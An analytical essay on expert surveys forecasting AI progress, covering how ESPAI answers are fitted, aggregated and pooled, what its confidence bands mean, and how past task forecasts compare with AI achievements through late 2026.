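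Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance.

AI Impacts used a later version of the data to check whether older people expected a shorter wait, as they would if everyone predicted a date near the end of their own life. The correlation between age and expected wait was practically zero (−0.017). Neither result supports the law for human-level AI. It might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, since these could save a forecaster from death more directly. If so, wishful thinking would be a more likely explanation for dates like 2045 than for answers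 to an HLMI question.

### Neutral names and uninformative invitations

Survey designers have tried to keep well-known ideas about AI from affecting the answers. Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would associate their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions, so they used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", and defined it by the jobs a machine could do.

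Other cues remained. The questionnaire's title included "artificial intelligence", which was also on the researchers' list of terms to avoid. The email invitation carried their names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Two of the four groups had attended conferences organized by the researchers, including one with "artificial general intelligence" in its name. Using a different term in the questionnaire was unlikely to make these attendees forget the debate.

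A neutral term may still have made skeptics more willing to reply, or kept some respondents from thinking of Kurzweil. To measure this, a survey could give everyone the same definition but call the milestone "HLMI" for a random half and "artificial general intelligence" for the rest.

ESPAI's organizers limited what their invitations revealed about the survey's questions. This mainly addresses selection. AI Impacts notes that most people decide whether to answer a survey before they see the questions, so they can't base that decision on a question they don't know is coming. It doesn't address dates that respondents remember once they reach the HLMI question, or the views that led them into AI research.

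### Showing respondents a forecast at random

Past surveys can't separate the four explanations because nobody controlled which respondents had heard which forecasts. An experiment could do so by randomly giving respondents one of four versions of the HLMI question:

1. The first version mentions no date.
2. The second asks whether HLMI will arrive before or after 2029, and explains that a computer picked the year at random.
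3. The third asks the same thing, but says that 2029 is Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI.
4. The fourth also summarizes his argument.

Everyone then gives their own 10, 50 and 90 percent years. If the second group gives earlier dates than the first, the cause is anchoring, because a random year carries no information. Any further shift in the third group shows deference to Kurzweil or his reputation, and a further shift in the fourth shows the effect of his reasons. If all four groups answer alike, selection and shared evidence become more likely explanations for any match with his dates.

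If the experiment had as many participants as answered the HLMI question in ESPAI 2023, each group would have about 430 people. A 95 percent interval for each group's median would run roughly from the 45th to the 55th percentile of answers, so the experiment could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

Many AI researchers already know Kurzweil's date, which is a harder problem. For them, the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder, not of years of exposure, so a null result wouldn't prove that he had never influenced them. The organizers could ask respondents at the end whether they had heard of Kurzweil's forecast, and run a parallel version with an obscure forecaster who expects HLMI much later. If the obscure forecast changed answers and Kurzweil's did not, respondents had probably already taken his into account.

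### Newer public dates

Kurzweil's date no longer stands out as early. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists AGI forecasts of 2026–2027 from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and 2029 from Elon Musk. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a year in its title. Researchers may well see such dates more often than they saw Kurzweil's.

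Deferring to company leaders is more complicated, because they know about unreleased systems but also have products to sell and money to raise. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader suspects that these leaders keep updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. Checking this would require each leader's past forecasts, with their dates and definitions, because a table with one forecast per person can't show how the predictions changed.

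The LEAP panel's answers from spring 2026 show that the experts did not simply copy the leaders' forecasts. Even for a 25 percent chance of AGI, the median expert's year was 2039, ten years after the latest of the leaders' dates. But LEAP's demanding definition of AGI may explain part of that gap, and the panelists might have given even later dates if they had never heard the leaders' forecasts.

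The median forecast among Epoch AI's forecasters was 2030, close to the company leaders' dates. Selection is a more obvious explanation for this than the influence of the leaders' predictions, given how most of the forecasters were recruited.

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) makes a public prediction part of the question by asking users whether Kurzweil will win his bet with Kapor. The 525 people who had forecast put the chance at 85 percent. A related question lets users choose their own date for a long, adversarial Turing test, and its median was May 2029. That closely matches Kurzweil's predicted year, but anyone who has watched chatbots improve could plausibly have guessed the same date.

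Metaculus also displays the current group forecast beside the question, so new users can see it before they answer. This may help them, but it also makes their forecasts less independent. The site could measure this effect by hiding the group forecast from a random half of new users until they had entered their own.

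## From individual answers to a published median

Each ESPAI respondent gives three numbers. The organizers clean the answers, fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves and publish a single date, such as 2047. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), this headline date is the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 50 percent. The shape of the fitted curves hardly affects that year, and the averaging rule mostly affects the early and late ends of the forecast, but the choice of which questions to pool can shift the headline date by decades.

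The cleaning is fairly light. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed fewer than 8 percent of 17,793 sets of answers about milestones. They dropped 568 because they were incomplete and 555 because the probability that a milestone had arrived fell over time, which is impossible. They converted answers such as 2033 to the intended 10 years and coded "never" as 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that small changes to the code and the cleaning between editions moved the 2022 HLMI date from 2059 to 2060.

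### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

The analysts need a whole curve for each person because the two question forms yield different points on that curve. One respondent might give the probability of reaching the milestone by year 20, and another the year by which that probability reaches 90 percent. Those answers can't be averaged directly, but with a curve for each person, an analyst can read off both people's probabilities for any year.

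In all three editions from 2016 to 2023, they used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du,

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100 percent. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how slowly it starts. For each person, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the curve's.

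Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The best fit has k ≈ 1.59 and θ ≈ 15.5 years:

| Years ahead | Her answer | Least-squares curve | Log-loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% | 89.7% |

(The last column uses a different measure of error, described below.)

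The curve misses all three points because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three given points. A gamma curve that passed exactly through her first two points would reach only 88.6 percent after 50 years. The fitted curve's errors are small. It reaches 50 percent at 19.8 years instead of 20, and 90 percent at 50.8 years instead of 50.

The fit also assigns probabilities she never stated. It gives HLMI a 98 percent chance within 80 years, although the highest probability on her form was 90 percent. A gamma curve always approaches 100 percent eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that HLMI will never arrive.

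Answers of zero are a bigger problem. At least 15 percent of the people who received the fixed-years form for FAOL gave it no chance within 50 years, and therefore none within 10 or 20. Any curve that stays at zero for 50 years fits those answers perfectly, whether it then rises in 2080 or in 3000.

### Squared error and log loss

Some respondents' answers fit a gamma curve much worse. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance of arrival within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. The curve's odds of arrival (the chance of arrival divided by the chance of non-arrival) are 777 times the respondent's.

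Squared error counts this as a miss of about 0.1, the same as fitting 60 percent to an answer of 50. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which is

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ is the curve's. Compared with a perfect fit, moving from 90 to 99.98 percent adds about 0.53 to this loss, while moving from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.02. A fit that minimizes log loss therefore avoids turning a 10 percent doubt into almost none.

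The choice of loss function matters for individual fits. When a gamma curve can't fit all three points, minimizing squared error tends to produce a curve that passes close to two of them and far from the third. In the worst cases, the third point has no effect on the curve. Adamczewski found that the poorly fitted point was always the 10 or the 90 percent answer, and he judges more than 15 percent of the fits extremely poor. Using log loss instead removed this pattern.

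However, the aggregate forecast barely moved, even when he replaced the gamma with other standard distributions or with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. (He developed the flexible curves himself and keeps their mathematics proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.) He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, except that most of the original fits were acceptable.

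Simple arithmetic explains some of it. If 15 percent of the curves overshot a 90 percent answer by 10 points in the same year, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. Near the middle of the HLMI forecast, a rise of that size shifts the date by roughly one to three years. In practice the misses fall in different years, and some cancel out.

### Three ways to combine people

To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities at each year. An analyst could instead take the median probability, or the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies n people's odds together and takes the nth root. Here are all three rules for three invented experts:

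| Year | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 2060 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 37% |
| 2100 | 95% | 90% | 20% | 68% | 90% | 78% |

With linear interpolation between the rows, the same expert beliefs produce a combined forecast that reaches 50 percent in 2069 using the mean, in 2060 using the median and in 2073 using the geometric mean of odds.

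The median starts below the mean and ends above it. In 2040, Expert A's high probability raises the mean but not the median, and in 2100, Expert C's low probability lowers the mean. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the 2023 survey. The mean and the median gave very similar 50 percent years for HLMI and FAOL, so the headline dates depend less on the choice between them than the invented example might suggest. The median forecast concentrates more of its probability in the middle years than the mean forecast does.

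It's hard to say whether the median or the mean is better. The median keeps a few extreme answers from having much effect on the forecast, but it can change sharply when opinion is split. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0 percent and another near 100. If 51 percent of respondents are in the upper cluster, the median is close to 100 percent, but if 2 percent of respondents move to the lower cluster, it falls close to 0. The mean would move by only about 2 points. Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

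### Zeros, hundreds and very distant years

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that the ordinary mean nearly ignores differences between small probabilities. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 10, the mean is 5.5 percent. If the first expert says 0.1 percent instead, the mean is still 5.05, although she now thinks the event about ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds is

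√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.034, or about 3.2 percent,

in the first case, and

√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.0 percent,

in the second. This is an advantage if the expert has good reason to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. If she is merely overconfident, the rule gives her too much influence.

The rule doesn't work for ESPAI. An answer of 0 percent has odds of zero, which makes the product zero, so one such answer sets the aggregate to 0 percent however many others disagree. An answer of 100 percent has infinite odds and sets the aggregate to 100 percent. If both occur, the result is undefined. Many respondents typed 0 or 100, and many other people's fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0 or 100.

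An analyst could avoid this problem by raising every probability below some floor to that floor, and lowering every probability above some ceiling to that ceiling. But the choice of floor then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that with limits of about 10 and 90 percent, the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the ordinary mean for HLMI and FAOL. He calls these limits extreme, since half the respondents were explicitly asked for the years in which the probability would reach 10 and 90 percent.

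Averaging years instead of probabilities fails because a date can be arbitrarily late but can't be earlier than the present. With "never" coded as 100,000,000 years, four such answers among the 875 people given fixed probabilities are enough to produce the 457,000-year average mentioned earlier for a 90 percent chance of HLMI. Averaging probabilities avoids this because an answer of "never" counts as a probability of zero in every year that matters. Grace and colleagues found that their results didn't depend on the exact number they used for "never".

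Even without such answers, averaging years would give a different forecast from averaging probabilities. Suppose two experts have bell-shaped distributions centered on 2040 and 2080, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities gives two humps, with almost nothing around 2060, and a standard deviation of about 21 years. Averaging their years at each probability gives a single hump centered on 2060 with a standard deviation of 5 years, which hides the disagreement and favors years that both experts consider very unlikely. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same contrast with two normal distributions.

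Researchers haven't settled on one of these averages for general use. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work in which averaging quantiles (here, the years) did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. But *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that if individual ranges are too narrow, averaging quantiles can make the combined range too narrow. Since people's ranges usually are too narrow, this counts against the method for AI surveys. The 2023 paper proposes a compromise that averages the curves at an angle between the vertical and the horizontal.

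With the median, it doesn't matter whether the experts' probabilities or their years are combined. In the table above, at least two of the three experts have reached 50 percent by 2060, so the median probability for that year is at least 50 percent. The same condition puts the median of their 50 percent years at 2060 or earlier. Adamczewski suspected that the two medians always agree but hadn't found a proof. *Angular Combining* reports that Hora and colleagues showed this in 2013.

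### Pooling the two question forms

The 2023 forecast of a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years ahead, combines the answers of two groups. The fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years (2040), and the fixed-years group's after 34 years (2057). The groups had 875 and 837 members, so averaging everyone's curves gives the two question forms almost equal weight.

The pooled median is 24 years, rather than the 25.5 you would get by averaging 17 and 34, because the analysts average probabilities, not dates. Interpolating from the fixed-years group's raw answers gives an average probability of about 39 percent at 24 years. The other group's average must be about 61 percent for the pooled curve to be at 50 percent.

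Neither group gave 2047 as its 50 percent year. If the organizers had assigned the forms in different proportions, the same population could have produced a published median anywhere from 2040 to 2057. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which form is more accurate, and they limit the error if one form is badly biased. The combined median could still be wrong, because both forms could be biased in the same direction.

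### Merging HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski also merges HLMI and FAOL, which Grace and colleagues report separately. He pools the curves from both questions, resamples the FAOL answers so that they count as much as the more numerous HLMI answers, and takes the median at each year.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method (Adamczewski's rerun) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
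| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun puts the 50 percent year for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. The 80 percent year of 2843 probably reflects how the fitted curves behave far beyond the respondents' answers more than what anyone believes about dates that distant.

The merged 50 percent year lies between the two original years, but the merged 80 percent year is earlier than both originals. Merging alone can't cause this, since a pooled average must lie between the averages it combines. The 80 percent year moved earlier because of the switch from mean to median, which reduces the influence of people who expect the milestone very late or never. Any comparison of 2103 with the original 80 percent years therefore combines the effects of merging and of switching to the median.

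Adamczewski's main argument for merging is that most readers will remember only one number, and that if the organizers publish two, other people will choose between them. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

If these seven papers were a random sample of all such papers, the true share giving only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42 to nearly 100 percent. Writers may have chosen HLMI for reasons other than wanting an early date. It comes first in the preprint's abstract, more than twice as many people answered it, and it sounds more like what most people mean by human-level AI. Whatever the reason, a reader who sees only 2047 can't tell that a similar question produced a median of 2116.

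The argument against merging is that 2073 may not reflect anyone's belief. It is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date. If the two questions describe different events, as some respondents may have thought, 2073 isn't a forecast of either. If they describe the same event, respondents' answers vary so much with wording that the merged date depends on which wordings the organizers happened to include. Equal weighting is also a choice, and weighting by the number of respondents would have favored HLMI.

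Adamczewski replies that anyone who objects to averaging inconsistent answers should also object to the 2047 figure, because it combines the two question forms. This is a fair point, but pooling the two forms is easier to defend than pooling HLMI with FAOL. The two forms ask about one event with one definition, so a coherent person has to give matching answers. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and only one comes with the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Even so, it would be better to print the separate results beside every pooled one.

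The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes the merged forecast's 20 and 80 percent years, 2048 and 2103. Its claim that timelines are longer depends on the comparison. The merged dates are later than the usual HLMI date because the merged forecast includes FAOL, not because Adamczewski found that the experts had been more doubtful about HLMI than reported.

A curve that extends a person's answers can approach 100 percent even if the person never went above 90, as it did for the respondent who gave 90 percent at 50 years. A commenter on the post noticed that at least a quarter of the experts seem to give automation a 100 percent chance by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. The post's author agreed that they must be overconfident. Some probably are, since respondents did type 100 percent for some questions, but nobody was asked about 2103,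 and that figure comes from the extended curves.

Adamczewski would prefer that people stop reporting only the 50 percent year. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests giving the 20 and 80 percent years, so readers can at least see that the forecast is a range.

### What the confidence band measures

The published charts show the aggregate forecast with a narrow 95 percent confidence band around it. This band does not show the range in which 95 percent of experts' views fall, nor does it have a 95 percent chance of containing the truth.

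Grace and colleagues described how they calculate the band around the average curve in their paper on the 2016 survey. They randomly draw a new sample from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the average curve. They do this 10,000 times, and the band covers the middle 95 percent of the results at each year. The band shows how much the average might have changed if a different set of similar researchers had answered.

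With a large sample, that average is very stable even when people disagree completely. Suppose half of 1,714 respondents give HLMI a 0 percent chance by some year and the other half give it 100 percent. The average is 50 percent, and the standard deviation of their answers is 50 points, the maximum possible. The standard error of the average is 50 / √1714 ≈ 1.2 points, so the band runs from about 48 to 52 percent and contains none of the respondents' answers.

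The band also narrows as the sample grows. The HLMI question had 461 usable responses in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, which should make the band about half as wide if opinions are equally spread out in both years. Grace and colleagues warn in their chart caption that the thinner band in 2023 comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean respondents' predictions converged.

To illustrate the disagreement, they plot a random selection of individual curves behind the average. Adamczewski replaces these with a shaded area covering the middle half of all the curves. The middle half of the merged forecasts runs from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance for 2048, and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103. He chose the middle half because the middle 95 percent would cover almost the entire chart.

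Some of that spread comes from the wording and not from differences between people, because the shaded area includes respondents who answered different questions. The 17-year gap between the question forms hardly affects the width of the narrow band, however, because each of the band's 10,000 samples contains roughly the same mix of forms as the original. Inviting ten times as many researchers would make the band about a third as wide but would not change the gap.

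Adamczewski has published his code, so others can change the fitting method, the averaging rule or the mix of questions and see how the date changes. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report, and Adamczewski says the organization plans to use the code for later editions.

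## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

HLMI and FAOL have not arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecasts of when they will. But ESPAI also asks about dozens of smaller tasks, and the dates forecast for many of them have passed. Those forecasts could help show which form of question gives better answers. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether fixed years or fixed probabilities were more accurate. Two reviews have since become the usual references on ESPAI's accuracy, but both judged the 2016 panel by its answers to the fixed-probabilities form.

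### Counting the tasks that are due

An expert's forecasts can only be checked as a group, because one that gives AI a 50 percent chance of doing a task by 2030 isn't wrong if AI first does it in 2035. If her forecasts are well calibrated, AI will be able to do about a tenth of the tasks by the years she gave a 10 percent chance, half by the years she gave a 50 percent chance, and nine-tenths by the years she gave a 90 percent chance.

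The count has to include tasks that are due but unreached. Leaving them out favors whichever wording gives earlier dates. Suppose ten tasks arrive 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years after a survey. One wording gives all ten a 50 percent year of 5, and the other gives them all a 50 percent year of 10. A reviewer looks at the results after six years, when three tasks have arrived:

| | Earlier wording | Later wording |
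|---|---|---|
| 50 percent year | 5 | 10 |
| Average miss on the three tasks reached | 1.7 years | 6 years |
| Tasks reached by the 50 percent year | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The earlier wording looks much better on the three reached tasks, although the later wording is perfectly calibrated. The reviewer can't know this in year 6, because the later wording's 50 percent year is still four years away. But she can already see signs that the earlier wording is poorly calibrated if she counts the eight tasks that had not arrived by year 5 as misses.

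Another solution is to pick one check date, find the forecast probability under each wording that each task would arrive by then, and compute a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task has arrived by the check date and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Unlike pinball loss, the Brier score doesn't require an arrival date, so tasks that haven't arrived are scored the same way as those that have.

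### Two reviews of the 2016 survey

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, took the panel's median answers for 32 tasks and asked which tasks had become feasible within five and a half years. ESPAI calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year and counted what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. His table gives this result:

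| Chance the panel gave after 5.5 years | Tasks | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49 percent | 20 | 6 |
| 50 to 89 percent | 7 | 3 |
| 90 percent or more | 1 | 1 |

He estimated that the panel expected AI to accomplish about nine tasks, and he counted ten that it had accomplished. The Brier score was 0.21. It rose to 0.26 when he multiplied all the panel's waiting times by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided them by 1.5.

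The panel was much better at judging the overall pace than at picking the tasks. Someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, which also implies nine arrivals, would have scored 0.22. Drawing straight lines between the panel's percentile points gives the same score, so Levermore's method, which rounds each probability down to 10, 50 or 90 percent, does not seem to be the main reason. The panel expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds within four years and simple Python programming in ten, but the programming came first.

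The verdicts are debatable. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks after comments from the writer Scott Alexander, who was preparing his own review. One was beating the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 percent of players, which isn't the same as beating the best. Levermore also ruled that no AI had earned high marks for a high school history essay. Counting the essay as a success would change the score to 0.24. That one verdict would worsen the score about half as much as making all the panel's waiting times 1.5 times as long.

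Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, did count the essay. He found that the 2016 panel had been too late on six tasks and too early on six, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The even split is less informative than it looks, because the panel's 50 percent years for 21 of the 32 tasks were 2024 or later. In 2023, those tasks could have arrived early or still be pending, but they could not be overdue.

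A fairer check uses only the eight tasks whose 50 percent years had passed by Levermore's cutoff. AI had achieved four of them by then. By Alexander's dates, it achieved poker on time and the other three within about a year of their 50 percent years. The forecasts may have been reasonably well calibrated or slightly too early, and eight tasks are too few to tell which.

Alexander judged the 2022 panel much more harshly. Nine tasks had arrived earlier than the panel expected and none later. The selection problem is worst here because the earliest 50 percent year in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no task could have been late by June 2023.

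The timing of the achievements is stronger evidence against the 2022 panel than that count. AI achieved eight of the nine tasks before the dates by which the panel gave them even a 10 percent chance. Three had been achieved by 2021, before the survey opened, including winning at poker, which respondents expected in 2027. Alexander's judges found that ChatGPT achieved five more within months, when the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. Those five errors aren't independent, since one product caused them all, but the panel also gave future dates for tasks AI had already achieved, which is an error under any scoring rule.

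Alexander suspects that experts' habit of placing milestones the same number of years away, whenever they are asked, affects these shorter forecasts too. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical task's 50 percent year moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if experts had kept naming the same number of years. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, despite seven years of rapid progress. This fits Alexander's suspicion. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky that the number of years it tended to name matched the pace of AI.

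*Mistakes*, Alexander's list of errors on his blog Astral Codex Ten, has no entry on the article up to December 2023. However, the article's table for 2016 lists transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved, while its table for 2022 lists both as unachieved. Under the 2022 grading, the 2016 panel's forecasts were too late on four tasks instead of six.

### The 2016 dates that have since passed

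By summer 2026, the 50 percent years for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. If the panel was well calibrated, AI should have achieved about 14 of those tasks on time. Levermore's ten tasks and the essay task make 11. The remaining candidates include translating as well as an amateur, reading text aloud and handling telephone banking, and today's models can very likely do at least three of these. A strict count would need the date when each task was achieved.

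The other four tasks had 50 percent years from 2036 to 2066. The latest was for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, which AI had done by autumn 2026, forty years early. The panel had also given this task a 10 percent chance of happening by 2026, so the forecast was less wrong than the forty-year gap suggests. If a panel is well calibrated, about three of 32 tasks should arrive by their 10 percent years. Theorem proving and the 3D scene task, which arrived in about 2021, are borderline cases. The Putnam mathematics competition is probably the third to arrive by its 10 percent year, 2031, since a system that proves publishable theorems should be able to match the top students.

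### Seven tasks from the 2023 survey

In 2023, respondents put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away. The two furthest away were solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27 years) and proving theorems publishable in top journals (22 years).

In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). That question, about the limits of efficient computation, had been open since the late 1970s. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

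METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of its software tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The evidence on research is less clear. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings.

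AI has improved more slowly in robotics than in mathematics. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid packed car parts on a production line with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

| Task in ESPAI 2023 | Forecast 50 percent year | Status in December 2026 | Source for the status |
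|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached | djbinder; Aaronson |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Reached | Aaronson |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Disputable | Epoch AI |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Very probably not reached | Artificial Analysis (indirect) |
| Fold laundry | 2033 or earlier | Disputable | Google DeepMind (indirect) |
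| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Very probably reached | METR (indirect) |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model without help | 2028 or earlier | Very probably reached | METR (indirect) |

"Indirect" means that the source measured related abilities and not the task itself.

The mathematics results are hard to dispute. AI wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous and old question, so the results hold up even if the Riemann proof is discounted because people helped with it. The word "publishable" also means that a paper can count before a journal accepts it.

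Whether AI can already write a "high-quality" machine learning paper depends on what "high-quality" means. AI might already be able to write a paper good enough for a workshop, but it might not be able to write one that Epoch AI would accept from its own researchers. The leading labs also have stronger models internally than the six that Epoch AI tested.

Whether robots have met the laundry-folding milestone depends on the human standard used. Levermore summarizes the task as folding "as well as humans", and Alexander as folding as well as "the best humans". Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed a robot folding clothes in 2024, but a demonstration doesn't establish that the robot can fold unfamiliar garments as well as a person.

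Every task that AI has not yet done is hard to score, because a task counts as "feasible" if a top lab *could* do it within a year. Levermore thinks Angry Birds remained unbeaten mostly because no lab seriously tried. He put a 40 to 50 percent chance on labs having achieved two of four neglected tasks, laundry among them, if they had started a year earlier. House wiring could be a similar case in principle, though a robot that can work safely inside walls seems much further off than a system that can beat a video game.

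These seven tasks aren't a fair sample of the 39. The mathematics tasks are included because their outcomes were striking, and the physical ones for contrast. If the 2023 panel was well calibrated, about four of the 39 tasks should arrive by their 10 percent years, so two striking results don't prove that the panel was too cautious overall. They do show that it misjudged the order of the tasks, since it expected robots to wire houses ten years before AI solved a famous open problem.

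### Scoring the two forms against each other

The 2016 survey is the best source for comparing the question forms because half its respondents gave probabilities for ten years ahead, and that date has now passed. Levermore couldn't yet use those answers in 2023, but he did compare the forms for ten tasks. The fixed-years answers implied a later date for five tasks, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. So the forms seem to differ less on tasks than on HLMI, where the fixed-years answers implied a wait twice as long in 2023.

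One of the five milestones was composing a song that reaches the US Top 40. Respondents given fixed probabilities said the chance would reach 50 percent in ten years, while those given fixed years put the chance within ten years at 27.5 percent. If AI had done this by summer 2026, the first answer would score 0.25 and the second 0.53. If it hadn't, they would score 0.25 and 0.08.

With many tasks like this one, the better score goes to the form whose probability is closer to the share that arrived. If a share *f* arrived, the fixed-years form wins when

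f × 0.725² + (1 − f) × 0.275² < 0.25,

which means when *f* is below about 39 percent, halfway between the two forecasts.

Even all 32 tasks might not be enough to show which form gives better forecasts. If AI had achieved half of them and the forms differed this much on every task, the fixed-probabilities form would lead by about 0.05 points per task, but chance alone would typically shift that lead by 0.04. A reliable result would take roughly 80 independent tasks, and AI tasks are far from independent.

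Alexander gives one example of a task that AI has achieved, sorting unfamiliar objects into groups. The forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2020 with fixed probabilities and in 2026 with fixed years. He dates the achievement to 2021, so the fixed-probabilities forecast was much closer. But this comparison has the problem illustrated by the ten-task example, because a task that has already been achieved tends to favor the earlier date.

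The 2023 survey is less useful for now. Each task received about 250 answers, or roughly 125 per form, so a 95 percent interval for the group median would run from about the 41st to the 59th percentile of answers. The larger problem is that the fixed-years form starts at ten years, so an analyst would have to extend those respondents' curves back to year 3 to estimate what chance they gave the mathematics tasks of being achieved by 2026.

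A proper comparison would need the answers to each task separated by form. That may be fairly easy for the 2023 edition, because Adamczewski says its source data come with his code. The comparison would also need judges to decide whether each task had been reached, including those that seem not to have been. The judges would have to agree beforehand on how to read the wording, and they should not have seen the forecasts.

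### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

ESPAI's respondents answered once, usually in a few minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which gathered 169 experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022, allowed much more thought and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute analyzed those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

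Participants clearly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
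| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Three of the four outcomes involve mathematics to some degree, so they partly reflect the same surprise as the ESPAI results. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

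Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports publishing group results.

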